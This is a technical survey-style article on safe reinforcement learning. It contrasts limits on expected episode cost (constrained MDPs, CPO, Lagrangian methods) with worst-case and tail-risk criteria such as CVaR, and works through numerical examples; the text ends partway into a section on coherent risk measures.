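# Expected-Cost, Risk-Sensitive and Worst-Case Constraints in Safe Reinforcement Learning

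## What it can mean for a learning agent to stay within a safety limit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, observes what follows, and receives a number that scores the result. Researchers have used the method to play Go and StarCraft and to control robots, mostly in simulators, where a mistake hurts nobody. Safe reinforcement learning tries to limit the harm an agent does while it pursues a high score. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it, in terms later surveys still use, as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it matters "to ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints".

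That definition leaves open what a safety constraint should limit. It could be the average harm an agent does, the harm in its worst few per cent of runs, the probability that it fails at all, or the harm it would do if its designers had misunderstood its environment. An agent can meet one of these requirements while badly failing another.

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found the term "safe" to be "heavily overloaded" because authors also apply it to agents that perform consistently across conditions, agents whose objective matches what people really want, and systems that let a human intervene. Researchers debating averages and worst cases mostly assume that someone has already written down what counts as harm.

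### Reward and cost

At each step, an agent observes the state of the environment (a robot's position and speed, say) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and yields a reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is called its policy. The policy is often a neural network, and is formally a probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. A complete run is an episode, and the total reward in it is the return. Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t for some γ below 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

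Safe reinforcement learning usually adds a cost to the reward signal at each step. The cost is never negative and records harm or unsafe behaviour. In Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, the default cost is 1 on any step in which the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone or touching a fragile vase, and 0 otherwise. The sum of these costs over an episode is the episode cost, C. The designer sets a budget, d, and asks the agent to earn as much reward as it can within that budget. When the budget limits the expected value of C, the problem is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).

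Subtracting the cost from the reward requires the designer to decide how heavily to penalize it. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates the problem with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and sets it too low relative to the fare, reckless driving is profitable. With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate instead, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), adds that designers cannot work out the right fine from the desired level of safety before training. Too small a penalty produces an unsafe agent, while too severe a penalty may produce one that learns nothing. The paper also argues that safety requirements have a saturation point, below which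 reducing the cost further does not make the agent usefully safer, and that a limit on cost expresses this directly.

One objection to constraints is that someone has to write the cost function, and a mistake there produces an unsafe agent just as a mistake in the reward would. Constraints may therefore only move the problem from the reward to the cost function. The reply to this objection is partly conjecture. People can teach a system its costs from human data, as they already do with rewards, and a rule against striking humans should transfer between tasks better than a reward for assembling widgets.

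The case for keeping cost separate from reward seems strong, but it doesn't require the safety limit to apply to an average, as a limit on the collision rate does.

### Two policies with the same average

A policy's cost varies between episodes because starting conditions vary (Safety Gym rearranges its layouts at the start of each episode), the policy may select actions at random, and the environment may respond unpredictably. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) explain in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that these factors together produce a distribution of episode costs. A budget is a single number, so a constraint has to reduce the distribution to something that can be compared with the budget.

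Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write every constraint as f(π) ≤ 0, where f maps a policy to a number. Of the seven common formulations they compare, three limit an expectation, one limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and three require the limit to hold with probability one. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly covers limits on both probability and percentile risk with a safety function defined over the whole trajectory.

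A small example shows how much depends on f. The budget is 25. Policy A has a cost of 10 in every episode. Policy B, from Tetteh and Fleming, has a cost of 0 in 90 out of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10.

| Summary of episode cost | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 (average of the worst 10% of episodes) | 10 | 100 |
| Probability of exceeding the budget of 25 | 0 | 0.1 |
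| Worst episode | 10 | 100 |

B's mean cost is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10, the same as A's. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) here averages only the worst 10% of episodes, which all have a cost of 100 in B, so B's CVaR is 100.

Both policies therefore satisfy an expected-cost constraint with 15 to spare, but only A keeps CVaR within a budget of 25. A chance constraint limits the probability of exceeding the budget. B satisfies it if the designer tolerates a 15% probability, but not if the limit is 5%. B also violates an almost-sure constraint, which requires every episode to stay within budget apart from events of probability zero. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other physical systems, notes more generally that an expected budget gives no guarantee about individual trajectories.

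The choice also affects what an agent learns. Many algorithms enforce the budget through a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight on cost that rises when average cost is above d and falls when it is below. Tetteh and Fleming point out that this weight responds only to the gap between the mean and the budget. Here the gap is −15 for both policies, so the constraint does not move training from B towards A. If B earned slightly more reward than A, it would be the correct solution to the problem as posed.

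Whether that is a bad answer depends on what the cost measures, which the statistics in the table don't show. If the cost is something that simply adds up, such as battery charge or wear on a joint, then a thousand episodes use about 10,000 units under either policy, and the average is what matters. If 100 stands for a wrecked machine or an injured person, B is plainly worse. But a designer who cared about how often *any* harm occurs would prefer B, because A does some harm in every episode and B in only one out of ten.

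### Chance and ignorance

The example assumes everyone knows B's odds. In practice, there are two reasons a designer may not know how the next episode will go.

One source of uncertainty is chance, because some episodes go badly even in a perfectly understood environment. This is usually called aleatoric uncertainty, and *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) describes it as randomness inherent to the environment, which more information does not reduce. The other source is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which environment the agent is in, and which more data helps reduce. García and Fernández call these inherent uncertainty and parameter uncertainty.

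Suppose engineers try policy B for 20 episodes. The probability that they see no costly episode is 0.9^20, or about 12%, and they may then well conclude that B is harmless. More trials would correct this mistake, but they would not make B's bad episodes rarer. Learning systems can also confuse uncertainty that more data would reduce with randomness that it would not. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) discusses a known failure in which an agent that seeks out whatever it cannot predict fixes on a television showing noise, because the noise never becomes predictable.

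Even with a large sample, cost estimates can be wrong if the simulator differs from the real environment. Suppose policy A learned in a simulator whose floor had more grip than the real one, and that it incurs a cost of 40 in every episode on the real floor. All four of its statistics looked excellent in the simulator, and measuring the tail more carefully there would not have revealed the higher cost.

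García and Fernández give a separate worst-case formula for each kind of uncertainty. The agent handles chance by maximising the return on the worst *trajectory* that could occur under its policy. It handles ignorance by maximising the *expected* return under the worst *model* in a stated set of possible models (the uncertainty set of a robust Markov decision process). The formula for ignorance therefore still contains an average. If the set contains only the model in which B behaves as described, B's robust expected cost is 10, which does not reveal the bad tenth of its outcomes.

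Authors disagree on whether robustness to a wrong model counts as safe reinforcement learning. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez use a working definition that includes it, while Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, treat robustness as a related field with a different problem.

### During training and afterwards

A limit also needs a period to which it applies. In OpenAI's example, a factory robot arm learning to assemble widgets may flail at random at first and could hit someone nearby, even if its finished policy is gentle. García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as requiring safety "during the learning and/or deployment processes", which can mean either period or both. Kushwaha and colleagues require safety in both.

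Safety throughout training is much harder to achieve. As García and Fernández observe, an agent that explores at random has to visit a dangerous state before it can label the state dangerous, so it needs outside knowledge in the form of demonstrations, a teacher, or a safe initial policy. Training in a simulator avoids the problem if the simulator is good enough.

Ray and colleagues therefore measure the two separately. For the policy, they report average return and average episode cost. For the training run, they report the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the number of steps taken. Across the 18 constrained Safety Gym environments, they tested PPO-Lagrangian, which adds an adjustable penalty on cost to PPO, a standard learning algorithm. Its constraint violation at the end of training was 2.6% of plain PPO's, but its cost rate over all of training was 24.5% of PPO's. Part of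 this gap is cost that the limit permitted, because the violation counts only cost above the limit, while the cost rate counts all cost. Still, the small final violation is a poor guide to how much cost the agent incurred during training.

The cost rate is also an average. Ray and colleagues concede that a training run with large swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one. This is the same problem as with policies A and B, except that the cost varies between stretches of training instead of between episodes. Tetteh and Fleming, by contrast, calculate CVaR from 100 episodes run after training, so it doesn't measure what the agent did while learning.

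### The four criteria of 2015, and their ancestors

These distinctions predate most work in deep reinforcement learning. García and Fernández's survey, submitted in December 2013, already divided the ways of building safety into an agent's objective into four groups: constrained, worst-case, risk-sensitive and other.

The constrained criterion maximises expected return over only those policies that satisfy stated conditions. In the work García and Fernández surveyed, these conditions often applied to the return itself, requiring its expectation to stay above a minimum or its variance below a maximum. Their main doubts were that the right threshold is hard to choose and that such limits do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term. Ray and colleagues later rejected limits on the return, arguing that they mix up task performance with safety.

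The worst-case criterion in this field goes back to *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (1994), where Heger warned that the expected value "can be treacherous" as a basis for decisions. In Heger's example, which García and Fernández reproduce, one policy has an expected return of 311 and a worst case of 44, while the other always returns 310 (ignoring a small discounted term common to both). An agent that maximises expected return chooses the first policy, gaining 1 on average but risking a return 266 lower than the second would give.

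Heger's remedy was a variant of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) of the return to expect after taking action a in state s. Ordinary Q-learning nudges the estimate towards each new result, so that good and bad luck average out. Heger's version keeps the minimum:

Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ · max over a′ of Q̂(s′, a′) )

Here r is the reward just received and s′ the state that followed. The estimate can only fall, which makes it a lower bound on value. The algorithm doesn't need to estimate any probabilities, but it therefore treats a disaster the same whether it happens once in ten episodes or once in a million. García and Fernández report that when Gaskett tried the method in 2003 on a simulated cliff edge with random disturbances, it was so pessimistic that it did more harm than good. Mihatsch and Neuneier's *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*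 (2002) calls the worst-case approach "typically too restrictive". Heger seems to have seen the problem early, and in other work from 1994 proposed ignoring returns so low that they occur with probability less than some α.

The risk-sensitive criterion is older still. Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972) replaced expected reward with the certain equivalent, the fixed amount that a decision-maker would accept in place of the gamble. Under exponential utility, and written for cost instead of reward, it is

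(1/β) · log E[exp(βC)]

where a larger positive β means a stronger aversion to risk. (García and Fernández write it for return, and the sign of their β flips between their general definition and this formula.) For small β it comes to roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance. Policy A scores 10 whatever β is. Policy B, whose variance is 900, scores 15.9 at β = 0.01, 24.7 at β = 0.02 and 55.1 at β = 0.05. With a budget of 25, then, B passes at 0.02 and fails at 0.05, and it is hard to see how a designer would read the right β off a safety standard.

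García and Fernández object that methods of this family equate risk with variance, though a policy with little variance can still be dangerous. That objection is fair when β is small but less so when it is large. At β = 0.05, the variance formula gives only 32.5 of the 55.1, and the rest comes from the extra weight that the exponential puts on B's worst episodes. The practical objection was probably more damaging, because the best policy under this criterion can change with time and for decades there was no obvious way to learn it without a model of the environment. Borkar's variant of Q-learning, from 2001 and 2002, was an exception.

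García and Fernández put measures from finance under "other", including value at risk, the cost level that at most a fraction α of episodes exceed. They also put CVaR there, in 2010 work by Morimura and colleagues that had been shown to work only on a toy problem with 14 states.

The four groups do not exactly match the kinds of limit in the table, because the classification mixes the choice of which summary of the distribution to use with the choice of whether to optimise or cap it. Heger's agent optimises its worst case, while an agent under an almost-sure constraint keeps its worst case within a cap and otherwise pursues reward as usual. CVaR can be either optimised or capped. Since 2015, researchers have mostly chosen to cap the summary they use. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the constrained criterion as the prevalent formalism of recent years, and Wachi and colleagues count a limit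 on expected cumulative cost among its most popular forms.

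## The case for limiting average cost

The theory of limits on average cost comes from operations research. Its standard reference is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), but the model is older. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) credits work from 1983 and 1985. Routledge, the publisher of Altman's book, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays and losses low and throughput high, and one chapter covers controlling a queue. Someone who runs a queue has good reason to care about the average delay. Much of the argument over average limits in safe reinforcement learning is about whether the average is also a suitable measure for harm.

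Altman's model takes an ordinary decision problem and adds one or more costs, each with its own limit. With a single cost c(s, a) per step, the problem is:

maximise J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

subject to J_C(π) = E[ Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d

Setting γ to 1 and stopping after a fixed number of steps turns J_C into the expected episode cost, E[C].

### Why averages are easy to work with

The main attraction of this model is that cost behaves mathematically just like reward. Let V_C(s) be the cost that an agent following π should expect from state s onwards, and P(s′|s, a) the probability of moving to state s′. Then:

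V_C(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) · [ c(s, a) + γ · Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) · V_C(s′) ]

Expected future cost is the cost of this step plus the discounted expected future cost from the next state. This is the Bellman equation that most reinforcement learning algorithms depend on, with cost in place of reward. A program that learns to predict reward can therefore learn to predict cost with a second copy of the same code.

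The equation works because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the parts depend on one another. Tail measures lack this property. Suppose an episode has two halves, and each half costs 100 with probability 0.1. The mean is 20 whether the two bad halves always coincide or never do. But the average of the worst 10% of episodes is 200 if they coincide and 100 if they don't, so you can't compute it from the halves separately. Wachi and colleagues give additivity as a reason expected-cost limits are popular, since the value of reward plus λ times cost is the value of the reward plus λ times the value of the cost.

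For problems with finitely many states and known probabilities, additivity also leads to an exact solution. Instead of searching over policies, the method searches over occupancy measures. An occupancy measure q(s, a) is the share of its (discounted) time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. Reward and cost are both weighted sums of these shares, so the whole problem becomes a linear programme, which standard software can solve:

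maximise Σ q(s, a) · r(s, a)

subject to Σ q(s, a) · c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) · d

and, for every state s′, Σ_a q(s′, a) = (1 − γ) · μ(s′) + γ · Σ q(s, a) · P(s′|s, a), with every q(s, a) ≥ 0

Here μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The last line keeps the shares consistent, because an agent can only be in a state as often as it starts there or arrives there. The safety limit is one extra constraint. Dividing q(s, a) by the total share of state s gives the probability that the best policy takes action a in s. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) still builds its learning algorithm on this programme.

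The other classical method puts a price λ on cost and solves:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ · ( J_C(π) − d )

For any fixed λ, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward r − λc. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) shows that, for problems with countably many states and under certain conditions, there is no duality gap, meaning that finding the best λ gives the same optimal value as solving the constrained problem directly.

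### When the best policy is a coin flip

The best policy under a limit on average cost can be random and exceed the budget in many episodes. Suppose an agent has two options in each episode. The first earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 50, the second earns 2 at no cost, and the budget is 25. If the agent takes the first option with probability p, its expected reward is 2 + 8p and its expected cost is 50p. Staying within the budget requires p to be at most ½, so the best policy chooses each option with probability ½. On average it earns 6 and costs exactly 25, but half its episodes cost twice the budget.

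A deterministic policy can do no better than 2 here, since always taking the risky option breaks the limit. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) notes that this is why backward induction, the usual method of finding the best final action and working back, fails under a constraint.

No fixed penalty weight reliably produces the coin flip either. At λ = 0.16, the risky option is worth 10 − 0.16 × 50 = 2, the same as the safe one, so every mixture of the two is equally good. The agent always takes the risk below 0.16 and never takes it above. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), an essay on a machine-learning blog, makes the general point that even with the correct weight, a solver may return a policy that breaks the limit or one that is needlessly cautious, because both are optimal for the penalised reward.

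The amount of randomness can be small. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) describes an optimum in which the controller randomly picks a deterministic policy at the start and then follows it. It cites a classical result that the draw needs at most one more policy than there are constraints. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) finds a "pleasing aesthetic property" in policies that randomise so little.

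For safety, though, the timing of the coin flip matters a great deal. If the episode above is divided into 100 steps, each offering a choice between a reward of 0.1 at a cost of 0.5 and a reward of 0.02 at no cost, an agent that flips once at the start still has episodes that cost either 0 or 50. An agent that flips at every step has the same expected reward and expected cost, but the standard deviation of its episode cost is only 2.5, and its worst tenth of episodes cost about 29 on average. The two agents have identical occupancy measures, so the linear programme cannot distinguish them.

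Randomisation is also hard to sell to users, according to the blog essay, because it raises questions of accountability and explanation, for example in autonomous driving. But requiring a deterministic policy reduces the achievable reward and makes the problem computationally harder, since even checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

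A linear programme needs a variable for every state-action pair, so it is unworkable for a robot whose state is a list of 102 real numbers. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) brought expected-cost limits to neural network policies. Its algorithm, CPO, is designed to keep every policy during training within the cost limit, not only the final one.

The difficulty is that the surest way to measure a new policy's cost is to run it, and by then the harm is done. CPO instead predicts the cost from episodes that the current policy π_k has already produced. It uses the cost advantage A_C(s, a), which is the extra cost to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and then returns to π_k, compared with following π_k all along. The predicted cost has to fit the budget:

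J_C(π_k) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

The states in this expectation come from the current policy and the actions from the new one. This *surrogate* constraint is inaccurate to the extent that the new policy leads the agent to different states. Achiam and colleagues first derive an update that is certain to respect the budget, because it adds a penalty to the predicted cost for any change in the policy's action probabilities. But with γ close to 1, the penalty is so steep that the policy would hardly change. CPO replaces it with a trust region, a cap δ on the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the old and new action probabilities. The cap limits the error but doesn't strictly guarantee that the update respects the budget.

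The next step is to solve for the update. CPO treats reward and cost as linear in the network's parameters near their current values, and the divergence as quadratic. The resulting problem has thousands of unknowns, but its dual, an equivalent problem in which the unknowns are prices on the constraints, has only two when there is one cost limit. These are λ for the trust region and ν for the budget, and a formula gives both. The new parameters are:

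θ_new = θ_k + (1/λ) · H⁻¹ · (g − νb)

Here g is the direction that raises reward fastest, b is the direction that raises cost fastest, and H is the curvature of the divergence. Each update moves the policy towards higher reward, with a correction for cost weighted by ν. CPO calculates ν from scratch at every update, then shortens the step if necessary until the sampled constraints hold.

Approximation errors can still leave the policy so far above the cost limit that no step inside the trust region can satisfy the constraint. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and only reduces cost. To add a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues also use cost shaping, which raises the cost before the agent enters an unsafe state. They add to each step's cost the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, as estimated by a small network that learns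 alongside the policy.

What remains of the guarantee is a bound on how far one update can overshoot:

J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

The term ε is the size of the new policy's largest expected cost advantage in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the factor in front of ε is 0.1414 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400. The experiments used γ = 0.995, which raises the factor to about 5,600, and cost budgets between 0.1 and 10. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 200 at that γ, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.035. ε shrinks as the new policy approaches the old one, and is zero if they are identical. But it is a maximum over all states, while the trust region limits only the average change. The bound explains why small steps help, but its numerical value is of little use to a safety engineer. It also limits only expected cost, so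 it would permit the coin flip even with no slack.

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In Circle, a robot earns reward for running around a wide circle and incurs a cost whenever it leaves a much narrower strip. For the simplest robot, a point mass, the circle has a radius of 15 and the strip extends 2.5 to either side of the centre. In Gather, the robot earns reward for collecting apples and incurs a cost for each bomb it picks up. The point mass and a four-legged "ant" did both tasks, and a simple humanoid did only Circle. TRPO, the unconstrained algorithm on which CPO builds, learned behaviour that broke the cost limits. CPO kept average cost close to the limit in every environment, and almost exactly at it in the two with the point mass.

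Achiam and colleagues mainly compared CPO with primal-dual optimisation, which puts a penalty weight on cost and adjusts it gradually from one update to the next. They gave both methods the same trust-region steps. Primal-dual optimisation usually met the cost limit by the end of training, but not throughout it. In the ant's version of Circle, it more or less satisfied the constraint until around iteration 350, when the ant learned to run. Cost then spiked because the penalty weight could not rise fast enough. Starting with a very high weight of 1,000 kept the point mass within its limits, but could substantially reduce its reward.

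They also tried fixed penalties. On the ant's Circle task, agents given a penalty of 1 per unit of cost pursued reward and incurred massive costs, while agents given a penalty of 5 never learned to earn any reward. This is roughly what we would expect from the coin-flip example, where the agent switches from always taking the risk to never taking it at a single penalty value.

The results are good evidence that CPO can control average cost, at least on these tasks. Most of the published curves show the shaped cost, which the algorithm constrained, but a separate comparison using the true cost found that CPO nearly met the limit even without shaping. Its advantage over simpler methods has not held up as well. Ray and colleagues, who ran CPO without shaping, found that Lagrangian methods met the cost limits in Safety Gym far more reliably.

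Zhang and colleagues attribute CPO's difficulties to errors from limited samples, from the linear and quadratic approximations, and from the approximate inversion of H. Their algorithm avoids the last two. It first solves directly for the best updated policy, multiplying the current probability of each action by exp((A − νA_C)/λ), where A is the reward advantage, and rescaling. It then trains the network to match that policy. However, it still adjusts ν gradually, much as primal-dual optimisation does.

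### Adjusting the price as the agent learns

That gradual adjustment is the heart of the Lagrangian methods. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm updates the price:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η · ( J_C(π) − d ) )

The method then improves the policy as any ordinary algorithm would, but on reward minus λ times cost. It is easy to add to existing code, which probably explains much of its popularity.

The weakness of the Lagrangian method is that it overshoots. With a budget of 25, a step size η of 0.01 and a policy whose episodes cost 75 on average, the Lagrange multiplier at first rises by 0.5 per update, then more slowly as average cost falls to 25. The multiplier is then at its highest, so cost keeps falling. The multiplier decreases only while the agent is under budget, and by the time it is low enough to stop discouraging useful behaviour, it may go on to fall too low.

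Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as integral control, in which a controller responds only to accumulated past error. They added the other two terms of a standard industrial controller: a proportional term, which responds to the size of the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast cost is changing. Their analysis shows that the proportional term damps the oscillations and that neither term changes the solution the method settles on. On a Safety Gym task with a four-legged robot and a cost limit of 200, cost swung above and below the limit throughout training under the integral-only method, and the added terms largely removed these swings.

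The improvement may not be general. *Saute RL* (2022), which used both methods as baselines for a stricter kind of constraint, found no significant difference between them even after considerable tuning. On a wheeled-robot task, for instance, mean costs were 13.72 with the extra terms and 16.65 without. The extra terms presumably help most where the plain method oscillates badly.

Researchers also disagree about how fast to update the Lagrange multiplier, the weight placed on cost. According to Stooke and colleagues, proofs that Lagrangian methods converge have relied on changing the multiplier more slowly than the policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* argues for the reverse. It simulates a problem with one state and two actions, where the best policy is again to choose each action with equal probability. When the multiplier changed slowly, the policy swung endlessly between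 always taking one action and always taking the other. With a slow policy and a fast multiplier, the policy oscillated somewhat but converged on equal probabilities. The simulation is tiny and has no noise, and the proofs rest on assumptions that may exclude it, but it suggests that updating the multiplier slowly can fail when the best policy is random.

### When an average is the right thing to limit

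So far the case for averages is mostly one of convenience. The better arguments are about the nature of harm.

Ray and colleagues say that equal sums of cost typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk. This is hard to dispute for harms that add up, such as the wear on a robot that Stooke and colleagues give as an example, because over many episodes the total stays close to its mean even for an erratic policy. Policy B, which has a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten, has a mean cost of 10 per episode and a standard deviation of 30. Over 10,000 independent episodes, its expected total cost is 100,000, with a standard deviation of 3,000, or 3%.

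That calculation depends heavily on the episodes being independent. If B's bad episodes all fall on icy days, and 10,000 vehicles are on the same roads, then the fleet's cost on any one day is either zero or a million. The long-run average is still the same, but a company or a hospital might not survive long enough for its costs to average out.

A more obvious objection is that harms differ in kind, and no number of scratched bumpers adds up to a death. The defender can answer that the cost function should reflect this. If a crash is a thousand times as bad as a scratch, the designer can charge a thousand times as much for it. Ray and colleagues argue that well-designed cost functions can express a "quite vast" range of constraints. They can even express a limit on the probability of a bad episode: charge 1 at the moment an episode's running total passes 25, and nothing otherwise, and the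 average cost is exactly the probability of exceeding 25. (The agent then has to keep track of the running total, which makes the problem larger.)

This seems to me the strongest defence of averaging, but it requires someone to know how much worse a crash is than a scratch. Weighing one against the other is the same sort of trade-off that constraints were supposed to remove from the reward. Altman's model can avoid this by setting a separate limit for each kind of harm, but Ray and colleagues combined all the hazards in their experiments into one cost.

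People also state some safety targets as averages, such as the acceptable collision rate in OpenAI's self-driving example. If each collision has a cost of 1, a target of one collision per 100,000 trips is a limit of 0.00001 on the average cost per trip. Anyone with the records can estimate compliance by dividing collisions by trips, without modeling the car or how its accidents are distributed.

The experiments with CPO also support specifying safety separately from the task. When the ant learned to run, the penalty needed to keep it within the limit jumped. A penalty that is right for a clumsy agent can therefore be wrong for a capable one, even though nobody's view of the harm has changed. Ray and colleagues also note that a fixed penalty that produces a safe final policy may still allow violations throughout training.

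Some researchers doubt that a separate cost is necessary. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* observes that constrained problems conflict with a narrow reading of the hypothesis, because in general no single reward over the same states and actions is equivalent to them. In the coin-flip example, whatever rewards the designer assigns to the two options, one of them will be at least as good as any mixture, so no reward makes the fair coin the only best policy. A constraint can therefore express something that a reward can't, although here it expresses a preference for gambling with the budget.

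### What a limit on the mean implies about the tail

A limit on average cost does give some protection against very bad episodes. Cost is never negative, so no episode can be good enough to cancel out a disaster in another. Markov's inequality makes this precise:

P( C ≥ t ) ≤ E[C] / t

If the mean cost is 25, at most half of all episodes can cost 50 or more, and at most a tenth can cost 250 or more. The coin-flip policy exactly reaches the first limit.

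A similar bound holds for CVaR. The mean is a weighted average of the worst fraction α of episodes and all the others:

E[C] = α · CVaR + (1 − α) · (average of the others)

Episodes outside the worst fraction α have an average cost of at least zero, so CVaR, the average cost within that fraction, can be at most E[C]/α. Limiting the mean cost to 2.5 therefore guarantees that the worst tenth of episodes average no more than 25.

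| Budget for the mean | Worst 10% average at most | Worst 1% average at most | Probability of costing 100 or more is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 250 | 2,500 | 25% |
| 2.5 | 25 | 250 | 2.5% |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 25 | 0.25% |

These bounds cannot be improved without more information about the distribution, because Policy B's worst tenth of episodes average exactly ten times its mean. The bounds are also weak at ordinary budgets. A Safety Gym episode lasts 1,000 steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step. Under the budget of 25 that Ray and colleagues used, an agent could act unsafely at every step of one episode in 40, provided the other 39 had no cost.

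Limits on average cost are much more useful when cost counts accidents and the limit is well below 1. In the point-mass version of Gather, the limit was 0.1 bombs per episode. An agent that meets it can hit a bomb in at most about one episode in ten, so the limit on the average is in effect a limit on the probability of failure.

A designer who wants to limit cost in the worst episodes could therefore keep the expected-cost constraint and tighten its budget. This works in the coin-flip example. With a budget of 2.5, the agent takes the risky option in 5% of episodes and earns 2.4 on average. Half of the worst tenth of its episodes cost 50 and the other half cost zero, for an average of 25. A direct limit of 25 on the average cost of the worst tenth would also allow the risky option in at most 5% of episodes.

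But suppose there is also a third option, which earns 5 and always costs 10. A limit of 25 on the worst tenth of episodes lets the agent choose this option every time. A mean budget of 2.5 allows it in only a quarter of episodes, and the best average reward falls to 2.75. The agent gives up nearly half its reward to avoid rare high costs, which the third option doesn't have.

The bounds also apply only to the quantity the algorithm limits. Achiam and colleagues define their constraint on discounted cost, and with γ = 0.995 a violation at step 1,000 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start. A policy can therefore have a small mean discounted cost and still do a good deal of harm late in an episode.

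The choice of statistic makes no difference only when the budget is zero. A non-negative cost with a mean of zero is zero with probability one, so a policy that meets the average limit also meets all the stricter ones.

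## The case for limiting the worst few per cent of episodes

A designer who cannot accept policy B could lower the limit on average cost, but that also rules out policies whose costs are steady and modest. Limiting the bad episodes themselves is more direct. This makes most sense when harm is irreversible, as when a machine is wrecked, because safe episodes cannot undo the damage.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

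Both standard measures of the tail come from finance. Value at risk (VaR), the cost that at most a fraction α of episodes exceed, is:

VaR_α(C) = min { z : P(C > z) ≤ α }

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the worst fraction α. Some authors, including Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, let α stand for the remaining episodes, so their 0.9 is 0.1 here. For policy B the two measures come out as follows:

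| α | VaR of policy B | CVaR of policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 100 |

At α = 0.1, B's VaR is zero, and it would still be zero if each bad episode had a cost of a million. Chow and colleagues criticise VaR for this reason, though they find it useful when a failure is well defined, such as a collision, and only its probability matters.

Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that CVaR is the solution of a small minimisation problem:

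CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of { ν + (1/α) · E[ (C − ν)⁺ ] }

Here (C − ν)⁺ is the amount by which the cost exceeds a threshold ν, or zero if it doesn't. For policy B at α = 0.2, the expression is ν + 5 × 0.1 × (100 − ν) = 50 + 0.5ν for any ν between 0 and 100, and its lowest value is 50, at ν = 0. At α = 0.05 it is 200 − ν, which is lowest at ν = 100. In both cases the ν that minimises the expression is the VaR. At α = 0.1 every ν from 0 to 100 gives 100.

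The formula also changes the argument with the defenders of averages. A policy keeps its CVaR within a budget d exactly when some ν satisfies

E[ (C − ν)⁺ ] ≤ α · (d − ν)

With d = 25, α = 0.1 and ν = 20, the average excess over 20 may be at most 0.5 per episode. Policy A averages 0 and policy B averages 8. A CVaR limit is therefore a limit on an average, and a designer who knew the right threshold could write it into the cost function. CVaR has the advantage that the algorithm finds the threshold itself. A poor choice of ν can only make the limit stricter, since every ν gives a figure at least as high as the true CVaR.

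### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed four conditions for a sensible measure of risk in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999). For a measure ρ applied to costs X and Y, they are:

- If X never costs more than Y, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- Adding a fixed cost k to every outcome adds k to the risk.
- Multiplying every cost by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number.
- The risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

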